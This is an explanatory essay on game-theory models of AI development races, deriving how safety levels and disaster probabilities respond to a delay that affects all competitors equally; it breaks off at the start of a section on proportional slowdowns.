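# What formal AI race models predict about a delay that hits every competitor equally

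## Race models and the forms an equal delay can take

An AI race model is a simple game-theory model of developers who each want to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Economists had long used similar models for patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention and the first to succeed takes the reward. In the AI versions, a developer can finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions, but if its system then goes badly wrong, its rivals usually suffer too. The familiar result is that competing developers take fewer precautions than they would if they decided together.

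A *uniform delay* occurs when something outside the race slows or stops every competitor to the same degree. The extra time might ease the pressure and make developers more careful, or it might change nothing, since no one gains ground on anyone else. Few published models study such a delay, but many are detailed enough to work out its effects.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems. Such a halt could stop many competitors at once, and a race model can help to answer whether they would then take more care.

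### What a race model contains

The players in these models are teams, which may represent companies or states. Each team wants a prize that goes wholly or mostly to whoever is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats the prize as commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it but doesn't guarantee it. Other models give the whole prize to the leader.

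In these models, precautions slow a competitor down. In the simplest version, from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that plays safe moves one step along a track each round, and a company that plays unsafe moves one and a half. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), whose players are governments, describes safety as a tax on capability because checks and staged deployments slow a programme down. The assumption has some support outside the models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a firm that holds back a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, though the report doesn't estimate the size of this risk.

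Many models express precaution as a *safety level* from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The *disaster probability* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. It is a separate quantity, even when a model calculates it directly from the safety level. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, sets it at one minus the winner's safety level. A disaster usually destroys every team's stake, but in *Humans Are More Diverse* a setback cancels only the winner's own earnings.

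Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains an example small enough to follow by hand. Two countries each run an AI programme, and each either pauses it or advances. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two split evenly if they make the same choice. A country that advances alone takes all the control. Gan sets the chance of disaster at 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. (Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

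If both countries pause, each survives with probability 0.9 and receives 1 + 2 = 3, so its payoff after the cost of pausing is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both advance, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and its waiting rival gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better either way, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual pausing is not one, because either country would gain 0.7 by advancing instead. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Real teams don't have to compute it to reach it, either. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest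 that they could drift into it, as each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others' latest cuts.

### Four forms of uniform delay

A *date shift* moves every competitor's finishing date later by the same number of months. This would happen if an emergency order closed every large data centre for three months, all work stopped, and each team then resumed where it left off.

A *proportional slowdown* reduces every competitor's speed by the same fraction for the rest of its work. A lasting electricity shortage could do this by halving every developer's pace. The more work a team has left, the longer its delay.

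A *capability freeze* temporarily stops every developer's capability work while safety research continues. The obvious cause is an enforced government ban on training stronger models that still allows safety work. When the ban ends, developers have more *safety knowledge* (the accumulated results of safety research), and more chips if deliveries continued.

In a *compute freeze*, the stock of AI chips stops growing for everyone, while research continues on the chips already installed. An earthquake that shut the factories making the most advanced chips could cause one. Gan assumes in both papers that a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so a one-year outage would leave each lab with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The same outage could delay some labs by more months than others, because a team about to finish would lose very little, while a team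 with years of work ahead would lose growth its plans depended on.

A delay can also combine these forms. In one step of fitting the model of competing labs to numbers, Gan uses a "stopped-clock" pause, which freezes both capability and computing power for twelve months while safety research continues. Elsewhere in the same paper, computing power keeps growing during a pause.

The effect of an equal delay can depend on its form. In Gan's model of a contest between labs, the odds of winning depend only on the differences between arrival dates, so they don't change if every lab arrives a month later. If every lab instead works at half speed, a leader who would have arrived three months before its rival arrives six months before it, and its odds improve. Gan makes the point about equal shifts in arrival dates, and the result for half speed follows from the same formula.

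Actual proposals do not fit neatly into the four forms. The Business Times reported that Amodei also urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. The ban would be close to a date shift if developers sat idle, and closer to a capability freeze if they spent the time on safety research. If they kept improving their systems by other means, it might delay them very little.

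Whether a delay is equal depends on who counts as a competitor. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks is not an equal delay, because it binds only Anthropic and so changes the company's position in the race. A halt that bound only American firms would be equal among them but would set them back relative to everyone else. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that because the lead over China is so short, very low risk probably requires an international slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,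 was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so."

### A gap in capability and a gap in months

Race models often depend on the *gap*, the leader's advantage over the next team. Amodei's figures give it in months, while *Racing to the Precipice* expresses it as a difference in capability and does not model calendar time. The two measures can change separately, particularly under a uniform delay.

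Suppose two teams work at the same speed, and one is twelve months from the finish while the other is fifteen. A six-month date shift puts them at eighteen and twenty-one months, still three apart. Halving their speed instead puts them at twenty-four and thirty months, which doubles the gap to six months even though the gap in capability is unchanged on the day the slowdown begins.

A freeze can also make the measures diverge in the other direction. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan distinguishes three quantities that people often conflate when they talk about a "lead": the capability gap, the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now), and the catch-up time (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). The follower in the paper's example starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because about 81 percent of its initial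 progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. That source closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last part with its own slower research. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

If both sides pause capability work and keep to the pause, the capability gap does not change, but computing power continues to grow. A follower that secretly resumed work after twelve months would therefore catch up in 8.61 months. After twenty-four months it would need only 5.74, less than half the time it would have needed at the start of the pause. In Gan's equations, the growth of computing power is the only cause of this decline. Gan doesn't work out the case where the stock of chips also stays fixed during both the pause and the catch-up,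 but the equations imply that the catch-up time would then be the same whenever the follower resumed work.

### Three questions and a test

Asking whether the delay makes the race safer combines three questions: whether any team changes its safety level, whether the probability of disaster changes, and whether a disaster that is just as likely as before only comes later.

In many recent models, a delay can raise the probability of disaster even if every team stays exactly as careful as before. These models represent danger as a *hazard*, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. If existing systems carry such a hazard, and nobody learns anything that lowers it, waiting a year adds another year of exposure to it.

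The effect of a halt depends largely on where the hazard comes from. In *Racing to Ruin* it comes from developing the technology, not using it, so the risk ends when development stops. Firms in that model never restart after stopping. If the model is extended to a temporary halt, they resume with the same dangerous stretch of development ahead of them, and if their path is unchanged, the halt postpones the danger without reducing it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, the hazard depends on how far the most advanced system is above a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Firms there can choose between racing and pacing, which means developing no faster than safety advances. If an outside halt began above the threshold, some risk would remain until the threshold caught up. The answer to the second question therefore differs between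 the two models, even for the same halt with the same precautions before and after.

We can answer the first question by expressing the delay as a change in the model's quantities and checking whether any team's best choice changes, given what the others are doing. If no team's does, the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium.

In Gan's two-country model, a date shift of one year would make every gain and loss arrive a year later. (The following figures come from altering the numbers in Gan's payoff formulas; Gan does not report them.) At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, all four payoffs shrink by the same 3 percent, to about 2.43, 3.10, 0.97 and 0.58. Their order doesn't change, so both countries still advance. The chance of disaster is still 40 percent, but any disaster would happen a year later.

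If the countries incur their costs today and only the benefits are delayed, the payoffs no longer shrink in proportion. Against an advancing rival, advancing is now worth 1.8*d* − 0.8 and pausing 0.8*d* − 0.2, where *d* is the present value of one unit of delayed benefit. Advancing is better only while *d* exceeds 0.6. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, *d* falls to 0.6 after about 17 years, so advancing is still the better choice with a delay of a few months or years. But the conclusion now depends on the length of the delay and the discount rate, which did not matter when costs and benefits were delayed together.

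If safety research during a capability freeze halves each of the three disaster probabilities and the other numbers stay the same, mutual pausing is worth 2.65, advancing alone 3.7, mutual advancing 1.6 and waiting alone 0.7. Both countries still advance, so the fall in the probability of disaster from 40 to 20 percent comes entirely from what researchers learned during the halt.

The test checks whether an equilibrium survives a delay, but it cannot predict which one players will settle on when a game has more than one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two companies that must each play either always safe or always unsafe. When the maximum risk attached to unsafe play is below about 0.515, only mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium, and above about 0.921, only mutual safe play is. Between those values, both are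 equilibria. A uniform delay that did not change the payoffs would preserve both, but it could still give the companies a chance to talk and move from the unsafe equilibrium to the safe one. Gan's two countries could not do the same without a way to enforce an agreement, because each gets a higher payoff from advancing whatever the other does.

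## The racing-to-the-precipice model and its equilibrium

*Racing to the Precipice* lets any number of teams choose any safety level between 0 and 1, whereas the two countries in Gan's model could only pause or advance. It also solves for the equilibrium exactly. Armstrong and colleagues released it as a technical report in 2013 and published a journal version in 2016. Later authors still build on it.

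### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s*. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge to share AI profits, interpret capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources.

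From then on only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how bad it finds a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, at *e* = 0.4 a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. A winner with safety level *s* therefore expects a payoff of *s*, and every loser expects (1 − *e*)*s*.

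As Bova and colleagues point out, the disaster in the model only has to leave every firm with nothing. That could be the end of humanity, but it could also be an accident that leads governments to ban the technology.

Differences in capability can change a team's score by up to μ, while precautions can change it by at most 1, because *s* runs from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.1, the least capable team possible can overtake a fully careful team at the top of the capability range by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If μ is 5, that team could give up all its precautions and still finish far behind. So μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking, and when it is close to 0, the only equilibrium is to take almost no precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors think the technology largely determines μ.

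### When no team knows any capability

In the first of three information cases, no team knows even its own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew their resources and knowledge but not how hard AI was or which routes would lead to it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats the case as a lower bound on what competitors know, since a state usually has at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

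The teams have no information that would lead them to act differently, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. (With probability ε/μ its capability is so near the top of the range that the extra ε puts its score beyond any rival's reach. The remaining effects are of order ε² or smaller.)

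Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × *es*/μ. The cost arises in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway and now has a slightly more dangerous AI. That comes to ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

*es*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses a safety level of 1. The disaster probability is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ is at least *en*.

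With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If one team drops to 0.4, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent, but its expected payoff falls to 0.238. If it rises to 0.6 instead, its chance of winning falls to 40.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.243. These checks are calculated from the model's payoffs and do not appear in the paper.

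If both teams took full precautions instead, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, twice as much. But a team that cut its safety level to 0.8 while its rival stayed at 1 would win 68 percent of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.544, so full safety is not an equilibrium here.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability *x* can adjust its safety level to it, so its strategy is a rule *s*(*x*) rather than a single number. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the score *x* − *s*(*x*) increases with *x*. They argue that if extra capability reduced a team's chance of winning, the team would do better to destroy some of it. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all *n* − 1 rivals have less capability.

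Suppose again that one team cuts its safety level by ε. It now overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable than itself. Scores rise by 1 − *s*′(*x*) for each unit of capability, where *s*′ is the slope of the rule, so the extra score makes up for a capability deficit of ε/(1 − *s*′(*x*)). The probability that the strongest rival lies within that narrow band is

ε(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻² / [(1 − *s*′(*x*))μⁿ⁻¹].

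A rival in the band has almost the same capability, and so almost the same safety level, which means that overtaking it is again worth *es*. The cost of the cut is ε times the probability that the team would have won anyway, ε(*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling the common factors leaves

(*n* − 1)*e* *s*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)).

A rule of the form *s*(*x*) = *kx* satisfies this if (*n* − 1)*ek* = 1 − *k*. Solving for *k* gives

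*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions, because they are more likely to win anyway and have more to lose from a dangerous victory.

The range μ has dropped out of the rule, since it affects the gain and the cost in the same proportion. It still affects the danger, because it determines how capable the winner is likely to be. The highest of *n* capabilities averages *n*μ/(*n* + 1), so the disaster probability is

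1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]

as long as μ is below *en* − *e* + 1. Above that point some teams are capable enough to take full precautions, and the probability becomes (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

### When every team knows every capability

In the third case, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its capability lead over the next team. *Racing to the Precipice* derives that choice by working out when the runner-up would want to compete for first place.

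Suppose the leader chooses a safety level *s*. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. To win, it has to beat the leader's score while starting Δ behind, so its own safety level must be below *s* − Δ. Its payoff from winning would then also be below *s* − Δ, because a winner's payoff equals its safety level. Fighting is therefore worthwhile only if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

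The leader can take precautions up to Δ/*e* without tempting the runner-up. If it took fewer, it would still win but with a needlessly dangerous AI. It therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is at least *e*.

For example, suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and *e* = 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The runner-up's expected payoff from losing is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To win, it would need a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.2, so it does better by losing. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up's expected payoff from losing would be 0.25, but it could win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would therefore choose that level and win the race.

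The original paper does not give the runner-up's choice, but Emery-Xu and colleagues obtain it as (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, a limiting case of their own model. In the example this is 0.2, so both teams score 0.4, and the tie has to go to the leader. The choices are an equilibrium only if the runner-up is that close behind, because if it were more careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win. The runner-up's precautions have no direct effect on the disaster probability, because it never launches an AI, but they limit how careful the leader can be.

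The gap between the top two teams averages μ/(*n* + 1). For μ up to *e*, the disaster probability is therefore 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)]. For larger μ, the gap sometimes exceeds *e*, but the leader's safety level cannot exceed 1, which adds (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] to the disaster probability.

### The three cases with two teams

With *n* = 2, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams that don't know either team's capability both choose a safety level of 1/2, so the disaster probability is 1/2. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level to half that capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the disaster probability is 2/3. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them, which also averages 1/3, so the disaster probability is again 2/3.

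The last two cases agree for a reason. At maximum enmity, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/*n*. If that team turns out to be the most capable, its rivals' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *x*, and its average gap over the best of them is also *x*/*n*. It therefore takes exactly the precautions that it would take on average if it could see the gap. (The same logic applies to a sealed-bid auction in which capability is the value of the item, the score is the bid and safety is what the winner has left. Economists have long known that the average price in such an auction is the same whether or not bidders know each other's values, under conditions like these.)

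The agreement holds only on average. The following disaster probabilities, calculated from the formulas above, compare a race between unequal teams with a close one:

| What the teams know | Capabilities 0.9 and 0.2 | Capabilities 0.9 and 0.8 | Average over all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Their own capability | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Both capabilities | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

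The averages also differ when enmity is below 1 or μ is above 1. Armstrong and his co-authors describe private information as safer than public information at maximum enmity, but by their own formulas this is true only when μ is above 1; otherwise the two are equally dangerous.

The most capable team wins in all three cases, just as it would if every team took full precautions. The teams give up safety to gain an advantage, but in equilibrium none overtakes another. In Bova and colleagues' formula for the public case, a team's expected payoff is the average safety level multiplied by its expected payoff in a perfectly safe race. Here each team expects 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.17, instead of 0.5.

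### What the model leaves out

The model contains no dates, so a lead of 0.1 could mean a week or five years, and success is worth 1 whenever it comes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose a development speed at every date, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds.

The model also leaves out learning during the race. The disaster probability depends only on the winner's safety level, so research can't make a given level of precaution more effective. Nor can a team discover a danger halfway through and slow down in response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing over racing, but this model has no such effect.

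The teams' information is also fixed from the start, so no team observes its rivals and then revises its estimate of their capabilities or its own safety level. The model leaves out the gradual safety cuts that might lead real teams to the equilibrium.

Finally, teams in this model spend nothing on research or precautions, unlike the two countries in Gan's model, so a team that is certain to lose saves nothing by dropping out. The only drawback of precautions is a lower score. They also have no benefit apart from avoiding the disaster, although in practice a company might gain customers by having a reputation for reliable products.

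Anticipating objections, Armstrong and colleagues suggested in a footnote that the model could be extended by making information about capabilities uncertain, letting enmity differ between teams, adding uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and replacing the jump to equilibrium with a dynamic process. They still thought the simple model "enough to gain useful insights". In the abstract of the 2016 version they were a little more cautious, making the model's practical lessons conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

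Bova and colleagues also defend the model's simplicity. They acknowledge that it leaves out real competitors' ability to lobby, collaborate, disclose information, and monitor and punish one another. They think it still has the features needed to show what firms would gain from developing AI safely, and they expect many similar models to support their main conclusions. That is reasonable, but a conclusion that depends on leaving out one of the missing features could fail in a model that includes it.

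### Uncertain winners, dangerous losers and races without a fixed end

The most developed criticism comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who object that the highest score wins for certain. Research involves luck, and a weaker team may make the discovery first. In their two-state version, the probability that the first state wins is

exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is random. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain and the equilibrium converges to the original one. A lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65 percent of the time at *m* = 6 and over 99 percent of the time at *m* = 50.

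The change matters most when two teams know that they are equally capable. In the original model their gap is zero, so the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. This extreme prediction depends on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. With the new formula, cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by only ε*m*/4. (This calculation applies Emery-Xu and his co-authors' payoffs to evenly matched teams, and they do not report it.) Setting the gain, ε*m*/4 × *es*, equal to the cost, ε/2, gives *s* = 2/(*em*). At maximum enmity, both teams choose a safety level of 1/3 when *m* = 6 and take full precautions when *m* is 2 or less.

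Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a less decisive race is safer for most values of the other quantities, though they admit that decisiveness is hard to measure. They use the atomic bomb to illustrate how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how far extra effort would advance a programme. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast the remaining time accurately. On this reading, the original model suits the end of a race better than its beginning.

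Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also argue, in an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, that the behaviour of AI companies contradicts the original prediction, because leading labs regularly published their capabilities results and still invested significantly in safety. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the original model predicts some precautions whenever there is a gap, and full precautions when the gap is large or enmity is low. Testing the model would require knowing how much safety the labs gave up because of competition, which can't be inferred from their safety spending alone.

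The same authors object to the model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues had partly answered this in another footnote, which says that if a less careful team produces a disastrous AI first, it has "won" the race by definition. That covers a disaster caused by the first finished system, but not an accident during a test of an unfinished one, or a rival that launches its own dangerous system after losing.

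Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make the chance of avoiding a disaster depend on a weighted average of both teams' safety levels. Each team now bears less of the consequence of its own carelessness, so it cuts its precautions further. If the weights are equal and the win is again certain, their formula for teams that know nothing gives a safety level of 1/4 in the example with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, so the disaster probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Adding luck makes the race safer, while adding dangerous losers makes it riskier, so the probabilities in the original model could be too high or too low.

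In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticise this model and several other models of arms and technology races for being static. They argue that real races have no known end point and that their length depends partly on what the competitors do. A static model also can't show whether competitors would keep an agreement out of fear that breaking it would restart the race. In Stafford and Trager's dynamic model, the team that is behind can agree not to pursue one kind of technology while the leader shares other discoveries with it. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the other team could start racing again if the leader stopped. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams choose their safety levels only once, so none of them could carry out such a threat.

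## Applying an equal delay to the racing-to-the-precipice model

The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not represent time, so a delay can enter it only as a loss of capability. The effect of precautions lets us convert months into capability. Moving from no precautions to full ones lowers a team's score by one point. If in practice it also delays the team by twelve months, then one point corresponds to twelve months, and a six-month delay for every team lowers each team's capability by 0.5. In general, an equal delay lowers every team's capability by the same amount *d*.

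Neither the original paper nor the extensions by Bova and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues study such a loss. The following results come from applying one to their formulas.

### Why the safety levels stay the same

Suppose two teams have capabilities *c*₁ and *c*₂ and choose safety levels *s*₁ and *s*₂. After the delay, the difference between their scores is

(*c*₁ − *d* − *s*₁) − (*c*₂ − *d* − *s*₂) = (*c*₁ − *s*₁) − (*c*₂ − *s*₂).

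The delay cancels out, so whatever safety levels the teams choose, the same team wins as before.

The payoffs don't change either. They depend only on enmity and the winner's safety level, and capability matters only for deciding whose score is highest. Every combination of safety levels therefore gives each team the same payoff as before the delay. A team can gain by changing its safety level exactly when it could before, so the equilibria are the same. The winner takes the same precautions, and the probability of disaster doesn't change.

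When no team knows any capability, the possible capabilities now run from −*d* to μ − *d*. Negative values have no special meaning because only differences between teams matter. The range is as wide as before, so cutting safety by ε still raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each team still chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*).

When every team knows every capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends only on its lead. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the runner-up, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A delay that lowers both capabilities by 0.5 leaves them at 0.3 and 0.1, so the lead is still 0.2. The runner-up still needs a safety level below 0.2 to win and still expects a payoff of 0.2 from losing, so it still prefers to lose.

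The case where each team knows only its own capability looks different at first. Its rule, *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), seems to make a team less careful whenever it loses capability. But *x* in that formula is really the team's distance above the bottom of the range, which Armstrong and his co-authors put at zero. After the delay the bottom is at −*d*. A team with capability *y* now wins with probability [(*y* + *d*)/μ]ⁿ⁻¹, and repeating the derivation with this probability gives

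*s*(*y*) = (*y* + *d*)/(*en* − *e* + 1).

Since *y* + *d* is the team's capability before the delay, the team chooses the same safety level as before. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, a delay of 0.2 lowers a team's capability from 0.6 to 0.4 and shifts the range of possible capabilities to between −0.2 and 0.8. The team is still ahead of 60 percent of possible rivals, so it chooses the same safety level of 0.3 and expects the same payoff of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

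The even spread of capabilities is not essential. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a more general formula for two teams. When the higher score always wins, it becomes

*s*(*x*) = ∫ *F*(*c*)ᵉ d*c* / *F*(*x*)ᵉ,

where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a rival has less capability than *c*, and the integral covers all capabilities up to *x*. A team's safety level therefore depends on how its possible rivals are distributed below it. If the whole distribution moves down by *d* and the team moves with it, nothing in the formula changes.

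Adding luck to the race doesn't change the result either. In Emery-Xu and his co-authors' formula for the chance of winning, an equal loss of capability multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(−*md*), which cancels at every level of decisiveness. The result also holds when losers can cause disasters, because that changes only how the teams' safety levels combine, which doesn't depend on capability.

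An equal delay also leaves the stable outcomes unchanged in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. The paper models two states that each either race or pause. Their capabilities matter only through the gap between them, which stays the same if both lose an equal amount. Depending on the numbers, the stable outcome is that both race, that both pause, or that only the leader pauses, and in some cases mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

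The result may not hold under a different formula for winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) sets each developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance. A leader with a performance of 3 against a rival's 2 then wins 60 percent of the time. If each loses 1, the leader's chance rises to 67 percent, but if each loses half, it stays at 60. Gan notes that among the contest formulas that the economist Stergios Skaperdas derived from axioms in 1996, only the logistic one leaves the odds unchanged when every contestant gains or loses the same amount. So the result depends on the assumption that a lead of a given size is worth the same however far everyone has progressed.

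The model's lack of a date for success also matters. Bova and colleagues show that multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor doesn't affect the teams' choices, so a delay that made success worth 10 percent less to winners and losers alike would not change what they do. In contests with explicit dates, a delay can change costs and benefits by different amounts.

The teams don't need to know how long the delay *d* will last, provided that they know where they stood before it and that it is the same for everyone, because *d* then cancels out.

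However, the proof compares one equilibrium with another, and real teams may not have reached equilibrium when the delay begins. If they approach it through gradual safety cuts, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest, a longer race leaves more time for cuts. Suppose, for illustration, that two teams start with full precautions, cut their safety levels by 0.01 a month and are heading for an equilibrium of 0.5. A 30-month race would end at a safety level of 0.7. If a six-month delay stopped development but the teams kept lowering their planned safety levels at the same rate, the race would end at 0.64. The delay would make the race more dangerous without changing the equilibrium.

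### When a team thinks the delay hit it alone

The proof assumes that every team knows its rivals lost as much as it did. Take again two teams that know only their own capabilities, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and a delay that costs each of them 0.2. A team that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and thinks that it alone suffered will still compare itself with rivals between 0 and 1. It now believes that it is ahead of only 40 percent of them, so it cuts its safety level from 0.3 to 0.2. (This and the other figures for mistaken teams are calculations from the model's payoffs.)

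The cut leaves the team worse off by its own standards. If its rival understands the situation and keeps its old precautions, the mistaken team wins 80 percent of the time instead of 60, but its expected payoff falls from 0.18 to 0.16. If both teams make the mistake, both cut their precautions and neither gains much of an advantage. Assuming that a team that thinks it can't win takes no precautions, the disaster probability averaged over all races rises from 67 to about 77 percent.

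A team may lower its safety level even if it knows that the delay was equal. Suppose the team at 0.4 knows this but thinks its rival doesn't. It expects the rival to be less careful and therefore harder to beat, so its best response is a safety level of 0.25, still below the original 0.3. To keep the old equilibrium, the teams need common knowledge that the delay was equal, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

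The size of the reaction depends on what the teams knew before the delay. If they knew neither their own capability nor their rival's, a team that thinks it alone lost 0.2, and expects its rival to stay at 0.5, cuts its own safety level only to about 0.43. The reaction can be far stronger if they knew every capability but can't see how the delay affected the other team. At maximum enmity, a leader at 0.8 with a runner-up at 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the delay lowers the leader's capability to 0.6 and it thinks the runner-up wasn't delayed, it believes the two are level and takes no precautions.

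Mistakes can also make a race safer. A team that overestimates its rivals' losses will overestimate its lead and take more precautions than before.

AI developers could easily be uncertain how much time their rivals have lost. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival only after a deployment lag, because companies often keep systems private before releasing them. A lab that lost three months to a shortage would know about its own delay but might not learn of its rivals' delays until their next releases were late.

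A historical case from Emery-Xu and colleagues shows how long a mistake about a rival can last. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet leadership hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. By that year the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up instead of giving up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

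Emery-Xu and his co-authors explain the US missile build-up as the risky strategy of a state that believed its capability was low. The case supports the model's claim that such a state will compete harder, but their account describes the number of missiles and the pace of development, not any safety checks the United States skipped. The case also involved no delay.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum summary, public information about capabilities stops teams from wrongly believing that they are behind, but it can also reveal that they are nearly level and tempt them to cut corners. After an equal delay, teams could avoid that mistake without learning how close they are, because they only need to know that everyone lost the same amount of time. A government could show them this without revealing any lab's capabilities by publicly ordering a three-month halt and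 checking that every lab complied. If each lab instead experienced a series of power cuts separately, it would not know that the others had lost as much time.

### When a slowdown changes the size of a lead

A proportional slowdown reduces every team's progress by the same fraction instead of the same amount, so the loss doesn't cancel out when teams are compared. Its effect depends on what the teams are racing towards and how much precautions slow them down.

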